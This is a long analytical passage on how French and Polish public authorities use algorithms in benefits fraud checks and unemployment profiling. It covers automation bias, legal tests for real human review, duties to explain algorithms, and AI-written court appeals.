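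Generative AI could weaken this argument at France Travail. In June 2026 the agency's managers presented a plan for a language model that would read the file of a person under review and write a summary with "points of attention" to prepare the conclusions. La Quadrature du Net's *France Travail expérimente une IA générative de contrôle* (2026) reports that the agency expects the time saved to help it reach 1.5 million checks in 2027, 400,000 more than in 2026, with no extra staff. The model would not initially choose whom to check, and it would not contact anyone. But an adviser who approves a sanction on the basis of its summary would be drawing strongly on an automated result that concerns the outcome of the check, not only the choice of whom to check.

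The selection for a check is a better candidate for Article 22, because the score largely determines who goes on the list, but the effects of selection are disputed. Opponents of applying the article can argue that a check changes nobody's rights. On this view, claimants accept that the fund may check their claims at any time, and selection only brings forward a check that could have happened anyway. An official may read a file and close it without affecting the claimant, whereas OQ was refused a loan.

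In practice, a claimant who answers a request for documents late can lose payments until the matter is sorted out, as 1001web warns. Entrevue's *Fraude sociale, algorithmes et droits* reports that Claire Hédon, who heads the Défenseur des droits, has warned about false alarms, which can mean a suspended benefit and weeks spent proving good faith. For a household living on the RSA, a missed month is at least as serious as a refused loan. Service Public's *Unemployment benefits can now be suspended if fraud is suspected* (2026) explains that, since a law of 25 June 2026, France Travail can also provisionally suspend unemployment benefit when there are serious signs of fraud. A score should not count as such a sign, because it describes people who resemble the claimant, but it still determines whose files officials will search for signs.

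The preamble to the GDPR also helps the claimants. It gives the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as an example of automated decisions that national law may authorise, which would be odd if such monitoring never involved a decision. The history of the French law supports them too. In 2018 Joissains, the Senate's rapporteur, proposed a separate exemption for acts of inspection and investigation, which Parliament did not keep. The exemption would have been unnecessary if nobody thought the ban could apply to such acts.

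Whether a fraud score counts as an automated decision probably depends on the kind of check it triggers. Selecting someone for a first look at their file, without contacting them, affects them too little to count. The SCHUFA reasoning fits well when the score leads directly to a home visit or a demand for documents under threat of suspension, with no official deciding in between, although no French court has yet had to decide the point.

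### If selection is a decision

Article 47 exempts individual administrative decisions from the ban, but these settle a person's situation, which selecting someone for a check does not do. If selection were treated as an automated decision, it could therefore be serious enough to fall under the ban without qualifying for the exemption. The authority would then need a specific law or an official's involvement.

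A court could avoid this by reading the exemption broadly, but the exemption's conditions would still cause problems. The letter announcing the check would have to mention the algorithm, and the person would need a way to contest having been chosen. The family benefits score would also conflict with the ban on using sensitive data if receiving the disability allowance still raises the score, because the allowance reveals something about a person's health.

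Secrecy is the hardest obstacle, since a secret algorithm cannot be the sole basis of an individual decision. This rule hardly affects the DGFiP, as long as an auditor really chooses among the files that the program suggests. The benefits funds no longer face the problem because their new code is public, and its publication casts doubt on how useful the secrecy ever was. A fraudster who learns that single parents score high can do little except declare a partner who does not exist, which would usually reduce the benefit. France Travail has a better reason to worry about disclosure, since a jobseeker who knew its decision tree could post a CV online the same evening, though it is hard to see what harm that would do.

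The simplest solution is for an official to open each flagged file and decide, before anyone contacts the claimant, whether to check it. This would take less staff time than one might expect. The family benefits funds made 1.6 million checks on documents in 2025. Spending five minutes on each would take about 133,000 hours, or a year's work for some 83 people. Some of those checks did not begin with a score, so the real figure would be lower.

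### Choosing without a score

People also choose whom to check without a program, and their choices are not always better. Several thousand family benefit checks a year begin with a request from the police, according to La Quadrature du Net (2026). Departmental anti-fraud committees, which bring the police together with social administrations, pass the requests on. The police need only suspect that someone is drawing benefits unlawfully, and give no further justification. The association documented benefit checks on *gilets jaunes* protesters after their arrest at a demonstration.

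Information also passes from the police to inspectors. A former inspector described noting the number plates of cars parked outside the home of a woman who claimed to live alone, then asking the police who owned the cars. In November 2026 the association went to court to challenge the protocols behind these exchanges and the legislation that permits them.

La Quadrature du Net opposes the police requests as firmly as it opposes the scores. The requests are harder to examine, because an officer's suspicion leaves at most one sentence in a file, whereas outsiders can test a published score on thousands of invented households and measure whom it favours. But police requests lead to a few thousand checks a year, while the Cnaf calculates 13 million scores every month.

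Random selection treats people more equally than either of them. The deputies who listed the factors in the family benefits score argued that any targeting criterion marks out some people as likely fraudsters, whereas a lottery gives everyone the same chance of a check. But random selection finds fewer files that deserve a closer look. If the 33.2% came from files that nobody had targeted, France Travail would need to open about 3,000 files at random to find 1,000 of them, compared with about 2,000 chosen by the tool. Jobseekers might never notice most of these 1,000 extra first looks by officials, but an agency that wants 1.5 million checks from the same number of staff will struggle to fit them in.

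## Do officials correct the machine?

Having an official open each flagged file protects claimants only if the official sometimes rejects the flag. In France Travail's trial, officials seem to have dropped about half the files the tool flagged. In Poland, clerks could reject the category a computer gave to an unemployed person but almost never did.

Where French law requires a person to assess the file, as in university admissions, it relies on that person to reject the machine's recommendation when necessary. CNIL's *Contrôle humain, décisions hybrides* (2024) illustrates a similar intuition with the example of someone buying a home, who might take advice from ChatGPT but would seem unreasonable to let it make the final decision. However, a home buyer has weeks to think and their own money at stake, whereas an official may have to decide forty files in a morning.

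### Poland's profiles

From 2014, Polish employment offices used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. A clerk interviewed each person and entered 15 answers, which the program combined with basic data about the person. HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, notes that the questions sounded open but allowed only set answers. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 options. The program turned the answers into a score, which determined the profile.

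About 2% of unemployed people fell into profile I, 65% into profile II and 33% into profile III. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs, but could lose their entitlements if they did not cooperate. Those in profile III no longer had to look for work, but they lost access to much of the help.

The clerk could accept or refuse the computer's result. According to early statistics in *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions, clerks overrode the result in just under 1 in 100 cases. About a third of the people profiled were put in profile III.

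This would be harmless if the program had nearly always been right. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, concluded that the program did not meet basic methodological standards. The data on unemployed people were unreliable. The designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of the results of their analyses. These findings do not give an error rate, but a program built this way is unlikely to have been right 99 times out of 100.

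Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to find out why clerks who criticised the algorithm still hesitated to overrule it. They attribute this hesitation to circumstances, including national policy and the way each office worked. AlgorithmWatch says clerks hesitated because most lacked the time to consider a case in detail, and because they feared trouble with supervisors if somebody later questioned the decision.

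Some clerks also worked around the program without openly correcting it. For example, a clerk who thought someone deserved training could choose, from the fixed list of answers, the one likely to produce profile II, and the statistics would show the result as accepted. The 1% figure therefore probably understates the clerks' influence on outcomes. But hidden corrections are a poor safeguard because they leave no reasons on file, depend on which clerk a person meets, and keep the people in charge of the program from learning that it was wrong.

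The low override rate also fits the purpose of the reform. Local governments ran the employment offices, so the ministry could not tell them whom to help. Before the reform, about 90% of unemployed people belonged to a priority group, and clerks had a wide choice over who got the few places on offer. The ministry used profiling to regain some control over that choice. It wanted more uniform decisions but also wanted clerks to have the final say, and every override made decisions less uniform. Any authority that automates for consistency faces this conflict. A later government withdrew the program in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it on procedural data protection grounds.

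### What experiments find

The Polish figures don't show whether officials follow the computer because they trust it or because they fear a supervisor. Researchers can test this in experiments, where they control who gives the advice and whether it is wrong.

Public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran the best-known experiments on advice to public decision-makers. They gave participants in the Netherlands a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the same teacher. They told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. If people trust machines too much, they should follow the algorithm more often than the expert. Neither the first experiment, with 605 people, nor the second, with 904, found evidence that they did.

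The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

They published those results in 2021. The final version, from 2023, adds an experiment with 1,345 civil servants, which again found no automation bias and this time no selective adherence. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly treated thousands of families as fraudsters, partly because it relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The two researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness could fade as people forget the scandal.

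These experiments compare deference to a machine with deference to a human expert. The results suggest that an algorithm gets no special trust, but they don't show that officials can be relied on to correct a computer, because somebody who wrongly defers to both would show no difference between them. A rule that requires human review needs the reviewer to notice bad advice and act on it.

A newer experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), measures this more directly by comparing cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the general public. After five practice rounds with feedback on their accuracy, everyone did an identification task with advice from an AI system. On easy items where the advice was wrong, the estimated probability of following it was 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, trust in AI, experience with it and practice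 scores. The margins of error do not overlap. The gap may come from military training or from how the academy selects its cadets, and the comparison cannot separate the two.

More than four in five members of the public resisted the wrong advice, so people can correct a machine when a mistake is easy to see and they have nothing to lose by disagreeing. Conditions in an office are less favourable, and even small obstacles matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. The report concludes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

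In one recent study, an AI assistant helped people review court cases more accurately and quickly. When a debtor does not respond to a lawsuit, a court can issue a default judgment for the creditor, so a reviewer may be the only person who checks whether the claim is sound. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared people who reviewed such cases alone with people who used an assistant that cites passages from the case documents. The assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, which implies a rise from about 88% to about 94%, and cut the time spent on each legal requirement by more than a quarter. Reviewers with the assistant made 62% fewer errors about the balance of the debt and 48% fewer about the debtor's address.

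*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a risk score had the opposite effect. The score did not make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. Part of the reason may be that the debt reviewers could open the document and check the address, while nothing in a person's file can confirm or refute a 70% risk. If so, officials will correct wrong facts much more reliably than wrong predictions, and the family benefits score and the Polish profile are both predictions.

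### Why officials go along

Officials sometimes fail to correct the machine because of errors of judgment. Anchoring is the difficulty of moving away from a first impression. An official who sees a risk score of 82 before opening the file will tend to read it as a risky person's file. Automation bias is the tendency to trust the machine's result over one's own judgment. It can lead people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems the system has failed to flag. In the Affelnet case, nobody questioned a zero for a whole year's school results because nothing marked it as odd.

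A fairly simple remedy for anchoring is to have the official assess the file before seeing the program's result. But this saves no staff time, and authorities usually introduce these programs to save time. Doing it for a random sample of files is more realistic.

Time pressure is a different problem, because a clerk with four minutes per file may know that the program makes mistakes and still not have time to find them. Training that clerk to distrust the program would do little, except perhaps cause hasty overrides.

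Officials also have a motive to follow the machine that involves no mistake on their part. The Défenseur des droits cites the legal scholar Winston Maxwell, who observes that officials often have to justify departing from a recommendation but never have to justify following it. A wrong decision also looks more blameworthy if the official overruled the computer to reach it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a manager blames an official five times as much for wrongly overruling the program as for wrongly following it. An official who wants to avoid blame will then overrule the program only if they are more than five-sixths (about 83%) sure that it is wrong. At that point, a one-in-six chance of five units of blame for overruling equals a five-in-six chance of one unit for following. Even officials with no automation bias would therefore approve some results they believed were probably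 wrong.

Effort and blame probably also explain much of the difference between the French and Polish figures. A France Travail official who drops a flagged file has no more work to do on it, and the jobseeker has no check to complain about. In Poland, accepting the profile was the easier choice. An authority can roughly predict which way its staff will err by asking which answer takes less work and needs less explanation. It could then make the two answers more equal in effort, for instance by requiring a sentence of reasons for accepting an unfavourable result as well as for rejecting it. Staff might paste in the same sentence every time, but an auditor would at least notice that.

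It is often unclear who is responsible when an official approves a wrong result. The Défenseur des droits finds the liability of French officials uncertain in such cases, and quotes a warning that human supervisors can become "moral shock absorbers" who take the blame for a system they only partly control. An official who takes the blame in this way protects the authority more than the person affected by the decision.

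### Approval rates

The Conseil d'État has warned about token human involvement since 2014. In a study that year on digital technology and fundamental rights, it described systems that authorities present as decision aids but that staff almost always follow. It recommended confirming that human intervention must be real and not only formal, and setting out in non-binding guidance how to tell whether it is.

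A deputy, Philippe Le Ray, asked the government in October 2014 what it planned to do about this. The answer in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 67500* came in December 2016. The government said that its new digital law relied on transparency, and that authorities would publish the rules of their main algorithms and mention the use of an algorithm in each decision based on one. This addressed a different concern, since people can know that a program helped to decide their case without knowing whether anybody read the file. According to the Défenseur des droits, the guidance was still missing in 2024.

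In *Intelligence artificielle et action publique* (2022), a study for the Prime Minister, the Conseil d'État wrote that people are generally quick to endorse a machine's results. It concluded that authorities must supervise decision aids as well as fully automated systems. Most of the artificial intelligence it found in French public services was advisory, so the question of whether officials correct the machine arises far more often than that of full automation.

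The Conseil d'État regards the rate at which people approve a machine's results as one of the main signs of automation bias. The Défenseur des droits agrees that a rate of 100% casts serious doubt on whether an official intervened, but considers statistics alone a poor measure.

A high approval rate means little without an estimate of how often the program is wrong, because officials also approve nearly everything when the program is nearly always right. Suppose a program handles 10,000 files and officials change 100 of its results, an approval rate of 99%. If the program made exactly 100 mistakes, the officials may have caught them all. If it made 1,000, they missed at least 900.

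An authority can test whether officials correct the machine by giving a random sample of files to experienced officials who do not see the program's result, then comparing the answers. At 15 minutes each, 500 files would take 125 hours, less than a month's work for one person. The authority can also add files with known errors to the normal workload to see how many the officials catch, and stop those files before any decision goes out. The Défenseur des droits mentions proposals for such effectiveness tests. They are awkward to run, since staff may feel that the authority is testing them instead of the system, but they measure whether officials correct the program's errors, which is the assumption behind requiring human review by law.

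*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high correction rate is ambiguous too. It recommends combining figures with a review of individual cases, and checking the reasons for rejections, the time spent and the training of the staff. Selective adherence shows why the rate alone can mislead. Suppose a program wrongly refuses 100 people from each of two groups, and officials correct 60 refusals in one group and 10 in the other. They have corrected 70 errors out of 200, which looks like a respectable safeguard, but their corrections have produced unequal outcomes for two groups that the program treated alike.

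### What makes an intervention real

French law requires a person to assess the case in certain decisions, but it does not define what counts as an assessment. The Défenseur des droits derives two minimum conditions from the CNIL's opinions. The official must have authority, meaning that the organisation recognises their power to act on the result, and competence, meaning both the ability to judge the case and practical means such as enough time.

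Maxwell adds that officials should know how the algorithm works and where its limits lie, including the rules behind it and when its designers wrote them. They should also consider the case in its context and ask whether the person differs from the people in the data the program learned from. The EU's AI Act has a similar list for the people who oversee high-risk systems.

The Polish clerks had formal authority to refuse the profiling result, but their fear of supervisors weakened it. They also had too little time to judge cases competently. HIIG reports that the profiling confused both clerks and unemployed people, which suggests that the clerks did not know its limits well. Few could therefore have reflected seriously on an unusual case. Even so, a ministry lawyer could have argued that the decision was human because clerks had a button for refusing the result.

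*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* translates such conditions into workplace design. Staff should know that they may override the system, train on cases in which it is wrong, and see its confidence and main reasons when they decide. Overriding the system should not harm their careers, which is difficult to guarantee if managers measure staff by the number of files they close.

Two examples from the CNIL's work suggest how an official can usefully intervene. In one, an official examines each match individually, collecting more information if necessary, to rule out confusion between people with the same name. In the other, software that monitors online exams may only alert an invigilator to something unusual, and a person must check it before confirming any suspicion of cheating. In both, the official looks for information that the program lacked or could not interpret. An official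 who sees only the data that the program used, and applies the same rules, can do little more than repeat the calculation, as with income tax.

The Défenseur des droits wants each authority to set binding criteria for human involvement before it starts using a program. These would cover when officials intervene, whether they check the result for accuracy or exercise discretion, what else they consider, and what resources they have. Writing this down would immediately reveal weaknesses in some procedures. A large law faculty, for example, would have to state how little time its admissions committee has for each application.

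### Huttner's test

Even with good criteria, somebody has to establish what an official did in a particular case. The legal scholar Liane Huttner proposes to look instead at the result that the program delivers. A result is directly applicable if it is enough by itself to provide the substance of the decision. It must be

- clear, so that nobody needs to interpret it;
- precise, meaning detailed and applicable to the situation in question;
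- complete, so that it leaves no room for judgment.

If the State does not define human intervention, the Défenseur des droits suggests considering a rule that any decision based on a directly applicable result would automatically be treated as fully automated, whatever the official did. Huttner classifies each use of an algorithm rather than the algorithm itself, so the same program could be classified differently in different procedures.

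A French agency using the Polish profile would be a good hypothetical case for comparing the tests. "Profile III" needs no interpretation, applies to a named person and leaves nothing to add.

| What the clerk does with "profile III" | Test of real intervention | Direct-applicability test |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts it without reading the file | Fully automated | Fully automated |
| Talks to the person about their situation, then accepts it | Partly automated | Fully automated |
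| Talks to the person, then changes it to profile II | Partly automated | Fully automated, on a strict reading |

The bottom row looks odd because the computer's result did not become the decision. Huttner looks at how an authority uses a result, so one could argue that her test does not cover an overruled profile. In the other two rows, her test has a practical advantage. An unemployed person cannot know which of the two clerks handled their case, and may struggle to prove it in court, but anyone with a copy of the program's output can see that it was ready to use.

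The test also answers a philosophical objection to relying on human intervention. Writers such as Jacques Ellul and Günther Anders argued that tools are not neutral means under their user's full control. Anders wrote in 1956 that instruments are decisions made before we are given the chance to decide. The Polish clerks illustrate this fairly well. Even a clerk who overruled the computer had to fit the person's life into a list of 22 obstacles and then choose among three profiles.

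The drawback of Huttner's test is that a decision can count as fully automated even when an official reviews it carefully. Suppose a program calculates an exact amount of disability benefit, and an official spends an hour with the claimant before confirming it. The decision would still be fully automated under her test, and unlawful because the program uses health data. The Défenseur des droits notes that many programs in the social sector process such data, and calls for a debate on whether the ban on them is still appropriate.

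Authorities could also evade the test by making the program's results slightly less complete. A program could print "profile II or III" and leave the choice to the clerk, but if clerks learned that the first profile printed was the expected one, the program would still in effect make the choice. It would be more honest to have the program set out the facts and partial calculations and leave the official to finish the work.

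The two tests could also be combined by presuming that a decision based on a directly applicable result is fully automated unless the authority's records show what an official examined. The careful official in the disability example would then pass if they kept notes. In the Affelnet case, the lack of any committee records would have decided the question against the education authority, without an investigation into what each person had examined.

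## Explanation and appeal in place of a human decision

It is hard to prove afterwards what an official did with a file. French law avoids this problem for many decisions by letting an authority decide by algorithm alone if it tells people about the algorithm, explains it when they ask and has a person answer their appeals. The Conseil constitutionnel upheld this 2018 exemption largely because of these duties, so its justification depends on whether authorities carry them out.

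### The notice, the explanation and the published rules

The *loi pour une République numérique* of October 2016 requires an authority that bases an individual decision on an algorithm to say so on the decision. The Premier ministre's *Décret no 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017) sets the contents of the notice. It must give the algorithm's purpose, remind the reader of the right to ask for its rules, and explain how to ask and how to turn to the CADA, the commission on access to public documents. According to data.gouv.fr, the notice must also name the authority responsible, and companies as well as individuals have a right to receive it.

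The duty to give notice also covers partly automated decisions. A town that ranks grant applications with a scoring grid, and then has a committee choose among them, must give every applicant a notice. Since 1 July 2020, a fully automated decision without the notice has been void, but the law sets no penalty for omitting it from a partly automated one. An authority that forgot the notice therefore has an incentive to claim that an official looked at the file.

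A person who asks for an explanation must receive, in an intelligible form:

- how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision;
- the data it processed and where they came from;
- the parameters that applied to the person's situation, with any weights;
- the operations the program carried out.

This is much more than a general description. The parents of the pupil whom Affelnet refused everywhere found the 0.000 in her results because they obtained this kind of information. The list of data alone would have been enough for them to find it.

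If the authority does not reply to a request for an explanation within a month, this counts as a refusal, and the person then has two months to apply to the CADA. People normally have only two months to challenge an administrative decision in court (tax claims allow far longer), so someone who waits for the explanation before deciding whether to sue will often be too late. Filing an administrative appeal in the meantime restarts the period, but the person has to write it without knowing how the program processed their case.

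According to data.gouv.fr, these duties do not apply to algorithms covered by legal secrecy. Under the 2018 ruling, an authority cannot let such an algorithm decide alone, but if an official takes part, the authority can use it without telling the person affected that it exists.

Authorities must also publish the rules of the main algorithms behind their individual decisions, and the model notice has a space for a link to them. Publishing the rules helps people who have not yet received a decision, such as parents who want to know how a town scores nursery applications before they apply.

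### Fourteen requests

A computer scientist, a professor of public law and two student researchers at the university of Paris-Est Créteil tested these rights by using them (Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025, *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes*). In 2023 they chose fourteen algorithms belonging to public and private bodies, ranging from a metro ticket gate to the program that estimates the risk of tax fraud. For each one, they used up to three legal routes: the GDPR's right to information about an algorithm's logic, the 2016 right to its rules, and the right to obtain source code as an administrative document.

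They received six substantive replies, five of them refusals. The sixth came from Pôle emploi, now France Travail, which sent the source code of a program that assigns priorities to jobseekers' emails.

Fourteen requests are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the sample included private companies, which the 2016 law binds only when they perform a public service. But the researchers knew which articles to cite, so an ordinary claimant would be unlikely to do better. The one successful request produced code, which most people cannot read, and nobody sent the team an explanation of how a program had worked.

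### What the courts did with missing notices

The team then looked at how the CADA, the CNIL and the courts handle complaints. Anyone who wants to sue for a source code must go to the CADA first, so its opinions should be the best record of such disputes, but it could not supply a complete set. One of the researchers therefore applied to the CADA for them. In January 2024 it replied that it had neither software that could anonymise the opinions properly nor enough staff to do it by hand. It set itself a one-year deadline, which it missed.

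The CNIL had done little with the GDPR's right to information. Its caution has a long history. The 1978 law originally gave everyone the right to know and contest the reasoning behind automated results used against them, and Ducros and colleagues write that the CNIL played a major part in the near-abandonment of that right around 1990.

The team then searched the official database for court judgments between June 2022 and August 2024 that dealt with the 2016 article, and found 163, or about six a month. All but two concerned welfare benefits, mostly demands from family benefits funds and départements for repayment. One lawyer, Pierre-Henry Desfarges, acted in 90% of the cases. He had trained in internet law before specialising in benefits, and he brought the argument into his benefits cases. The concentration on benefits therefore reflects his career more than it reflects where authorities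 use algorithms.

| Outcome, counted from the study's list of cases | Judgments |
|---|---|
| Court rejected the application | 94 |
| Court annulled the decision, wholly or partly, on another ground | 66 |
| Court annulled the decision because it lacked the notice | 1 |
| Partial annulment, ground not stated | 1 |
| No need to rule | 1 |

Claimants won at least in part in about two cases out of five, so the judges did examine the files and often found fault with them. These claimants had a specialist lawyer, though, and others would probably win less often. Only the administrative court of Cergy-Pontoise annulled a decision because the notice was missing, in a December 2022 case about a demand to repay housing aid.

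Most of the other courts distinguished between choosing a file and deciding it. The claimants suspected that a risk score had triggered the check that led to the demand. The judges answered that a sworn official had established the debt, so the decision did not rest on an algorithm and needed no notice. This answer is sound as regards the amount, because the debt is the same however the file was chosen. But it also means that no one has to tell claimants that a program picked them. Ducros and colleagues suggest that claimants might do better to challenge the selection itself.

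Some of the other reasons are harder to defend. In five judgments, the court faulted the claimant for not proving that an algorithm had played a part, which a notice would have revealed. When only one party holds the evidence, French administrative judges normally ask that party for it. In another 37 judgments, the judges noted that the code provides for the authority to send the notice only to people who ask for it. Claimants would then have to request a notice before knowing whether there was one.

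The courts also disagree about which decisions the duty covers. Eight judgments limit it to decisions based solely on an algorithm, while five, including one by the Conseil d'État, extend it to decisions based wholly or partly on one. The Conseil d'État could settle the matter. Challenges to judgments on these benefits go straight there, without an ordinary appeal, but claimants almost never bring them. The researchers attribute this to discouragement and the difficulty of getting legal aid for such cases.

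Much of the confusion has been traced to Parliament. In 2016 the government opposed a compulsory notice and wanted authorities to decide when to inform people. The Senate insisted on the notice because people can hardly use a right to an explanation if they don't know that an algorithm exists. Two years later, Joissains's committee noted that authorities were reluctant to comply and proposed making any decision without the notice void. The government accepted this penalty but put it in the article on fully automated decisions, which gave the impression that it did not apply to partly automated ones.

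Ducros and colleagues think that the 2016 text already allowed judges to annul both kinds. French courts annul a decision for a formal defect only if the formality is substantial, such as a signature or a statement of reasons. The researchers argue that without the notice people cannot find out the real reasons. But an authority has to state its reasons without being asked, whereas it gives an algorithm's rules only on request, so a judge can reasonably treat the notice as part of the law on access to documents. Parliament could end the dispute by writing the penalty into the 2016 article as well.

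### Old code, few staff and contractors

An authority can have difficulty explaining a program. The tax administration, for example, was losing the programmers who understood its old code. The Défenseur des droits notes that public bodies also work with private contractors and research institutes. The official who opens a request may therefore never have seen the weights. The CADA, whose job is to promote access, could not prepare its own documents for release.

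Ducros and colleagues cite fieldwork by Loup Cellard at Etalab, the State's open data office, according to which administrations see algorithmic transparency as unrelated to giving reasons for a decision. An official who thinks this way is likely to treat a request as a technical matter and pass it to the IT department.

None of this excuses a missing notice. The State offers a model text with blanks for the purpose and contact address, and an authority needs to add it to its letters only once. Explanations take work for each request, but a rule-based program could print most of the explanation because it has just used the data, parameters and operations involved. The full income tax calculation for a couple with two children fits in an eight-line table.

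### Appeals written with AI

Few people ask how an algorithm works, but a growing number contest administrative decisions. New cases in the administrative courts rose from 240,000 in 2022 to 334,000 in 2025, and urgent applications from 47,000 to 73,000, according to the Conseil d'État's report on 2025. The Conseil d'État's *Rentrée 2026* (2026) gives 370,000 new cases for the latest twelve months and expects half a million within a few years. The courts issued 15% more judgments in a year, but new cases rose by 20%.

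AI is one of several causes. Didier-Roland Tabuteau, who headed the Conseil d'État until spring 2026, listed failures by authorities, often for lack of money, and increasingly complicated law. He then warned that applications are more numerous, longer and padded with nonexistent precedents.

AI's share of the increase is difficult to measure. Lyon Capitale's *Le tribunal administratif de Lyon se réorganise* (2025) attributes the city's rise mainly to foreigners' cases, which grew by 40% in three years. But the court expected 16,000 applications in 2025, up from 9,000 in 2022, so its other cases must have grown even faster. Martinique has very few foreigners' cases, yet applications there have risen by 35% since January 2026, according to Antilla's *Tribunal administratif de Martinique* (2026). The court's president cautiously mentioned AI. But the court had only about 900 cases in 2025, and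 it also received disputes over local elections in six communes, so the rise only hints at an effect of AI.

The administrative court in Rennes has begun to fine people, and in August 2026 it ordered a taxpayer to pay €500 after she asked it to cancel a VAT demand. The judge thought an AI tool had obviously written her application. Gameblog's *« Je pensais gagner du temps »* (2026) reports that she had not shown she first complained to the tax office, as the procedure requires, and that the same judge had already rejected a very similar application. The court later said that such texts look serious to the people who file them, but that lawyers often find them hollow and full of false references.

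In October the same court fined a student €750 after she challenged her rejection from a master's course in psychology. She had waited more than four months to bring an urgent application. According to Clubic's *Un juge croit reconnaître un texte rédigé avec Claude dans un recours* (2026), the judge pointed to long dashes, round bullet points and a mixture of straight and curly apostrophes as signs that it was written with Claude. Word processors produce these too, so they are poor evidence. The names of other people left in the text were better evidence that somebody was mass-producing applications.

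Two of her arguments are nevertheless familiar. She claimed that the head of the university had felt bound to follow the committee's opinion, and that the university had not put its selection criteria online. It was reasonable to ask who made the decision and by what rules. The judge found that the criteria's absence from the website did not prove there were none.

*Impôts, amendes… Utiliser l'intelligence artificielle pour déposer un recours* (Boursorama, 2026) explains that using AI to write an appeal is lawful. Judges can fine applicants up to €10,000 for abusive applications, whether or not they used AI. One lawyer quoted in the article expects judges to impose these fines more often.

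The increase also has a good side, because an appeal protects only people who make one, and chatbots help those who would never have managed to write the letter. *L'IA pour faire des économies dans le secteur public ?* (Guillaud, 2026) cites an estimate that people in Britain could recover about £20 billion in unclaimed benefits. Some of the requests that overload an authority may therefore come from people asking for what the law already gives them.

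The increase does change how much staff time full automation saves. Suppose an authority issues a million automated decisions a year (all figures here are invented). If an official spent five minutes on each, the work would take about 83,000 hours, or 52 full-time staff. If officials handled only appeals, at an hour each, the total would depend on how many people appealed.

| Share of people who appeal | Hours of work | Full-time staff |
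|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 6 |
| 3% | 30,000 | 19 |
| 8.3% | 83,000 | 52 |

The program would stop saving work only if people appealed at least one decision in twelve. If the appeal rate rose from 1% to 3%, the authority would still save a lot of work, but it would need three times as many people to answer appeals, and it may already have cut those jobs because of the saving.

Each request may also take longer than an hour to handle. Guillaud cites Chris Schmitz, a Berlin researcher who calls the phenomenon "agentic flooding" and points out that requests can become more complex as well as more numerous. One of the studies Guillaud cites found that people's own plain wording helps officials see what they need, while AI prose takes longer to process. This matters because an appeal is the main way to bring in a fact that the program had no field for. In the hardship grant example, one sentence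 about the fire helps the family more than several pages of precedents.

### Astrée

The Interior Ministry wants to use generative AI to help defend its decisions when foreigners challenge them in court, for example an order to leave France or the refusal of a residence permit. The news site Mediapart revealed the project, called Astrée, on 30 April 2026, as Zougmore (2026) reported. infoLibre's *Francia va a experimentar con IA cómo gestionar la inmigración*, a Spanish version of the investigation, describes a tool that would extract personal and administrative data from files and propose a defence brief for the prefecture, the State's local office.

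Development began with litigation over traffic offences. The ministry then chose Seine-Saint-Denis, Bouches-du-Rhône and Ille-et-Vilaine for the trial, with Paris and French Guiana as options, and planned to introduce the tool in late 2026 or early 2027. Foreigners' cases have risen by 33% in four years and make up 91% of the ministry's litigation. In its documents, the ministry describes some of the applications as repetitive and complains that legal departments no longer have time to think about strategy.

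A defence brief is one party's argument, and a judge decides the case, so Article 47's ban on fully automated answers to appeals does not apply to Astrée as the ministry has described it. An official quoted by infoLibre thinks that judges and lawyers would quickly notice mistakes in a brief, and that the mistakes could even help the foreigner. The official sees more danger in using AI to issue removal orders or place people in detention. In June 2026 the deputy Guillaume Gouffier Valente asked the minister, in a question published by the Assemblée nationale, how each application would still be examined strictly individually in an experiment with AI tools.

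This distinction is right in law, but it leaves out the review that can happen while an official prepares a defence. The lawyer Stéphane Maugendre told Mediapart about a client who could not renew her residence permit and received only automatic replies. She got an answer only after she went to court and her file reached the prefecture's litigation department. For people like her, the official who has to defend the decision may be the first to read the file properly, and can still tell the prefecture that the decision is wrong. If a program drafts the defence from extracted data, the prefecture could lose that review. Officials could also use the time saved to review doubtful files, but the ministry would have to ask them to do so.

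The Conseil d'État has also released six million euros for AI tools, according to franceinfo's *Face à l'explosion des contentieux administratifs*, and plans to test functions that help judges with analysing applications and drafting. The Ministère de la Justice's *IA au service de la Justice* (2026) lists the analysis of standardised briefs as a use of AI in foreigners' cases. By 2027, a chatbot could write an application, Astrée the reply and a third program the summary that the judge reads, though the administrative courts' charter reserves the decision for people.

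### Who answers the appeal

Judges still have time to make that decision a real one. If each of Lyon's 42 judges works 1,600 hours a year, 16,000 cases leave about 4 hours 10 minutes of one judge's time per case. With the 2022 caseload, the same staff would have had 7 hours 30 minutes. Hearings take up some of this time, and three judges often sit together, but an admissions committee has minutes per file.

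Administrative appeals go to the authority that made the decision, and the official who answers them is much less protected from the pressure of a heavy caseload. Astrée or a similar program could draft these replies too. Article 47 would then apply, and an official who signed a hundred drafts a day without reading the appeals would probably violate it, although the person receiving the reply could hardly tell.

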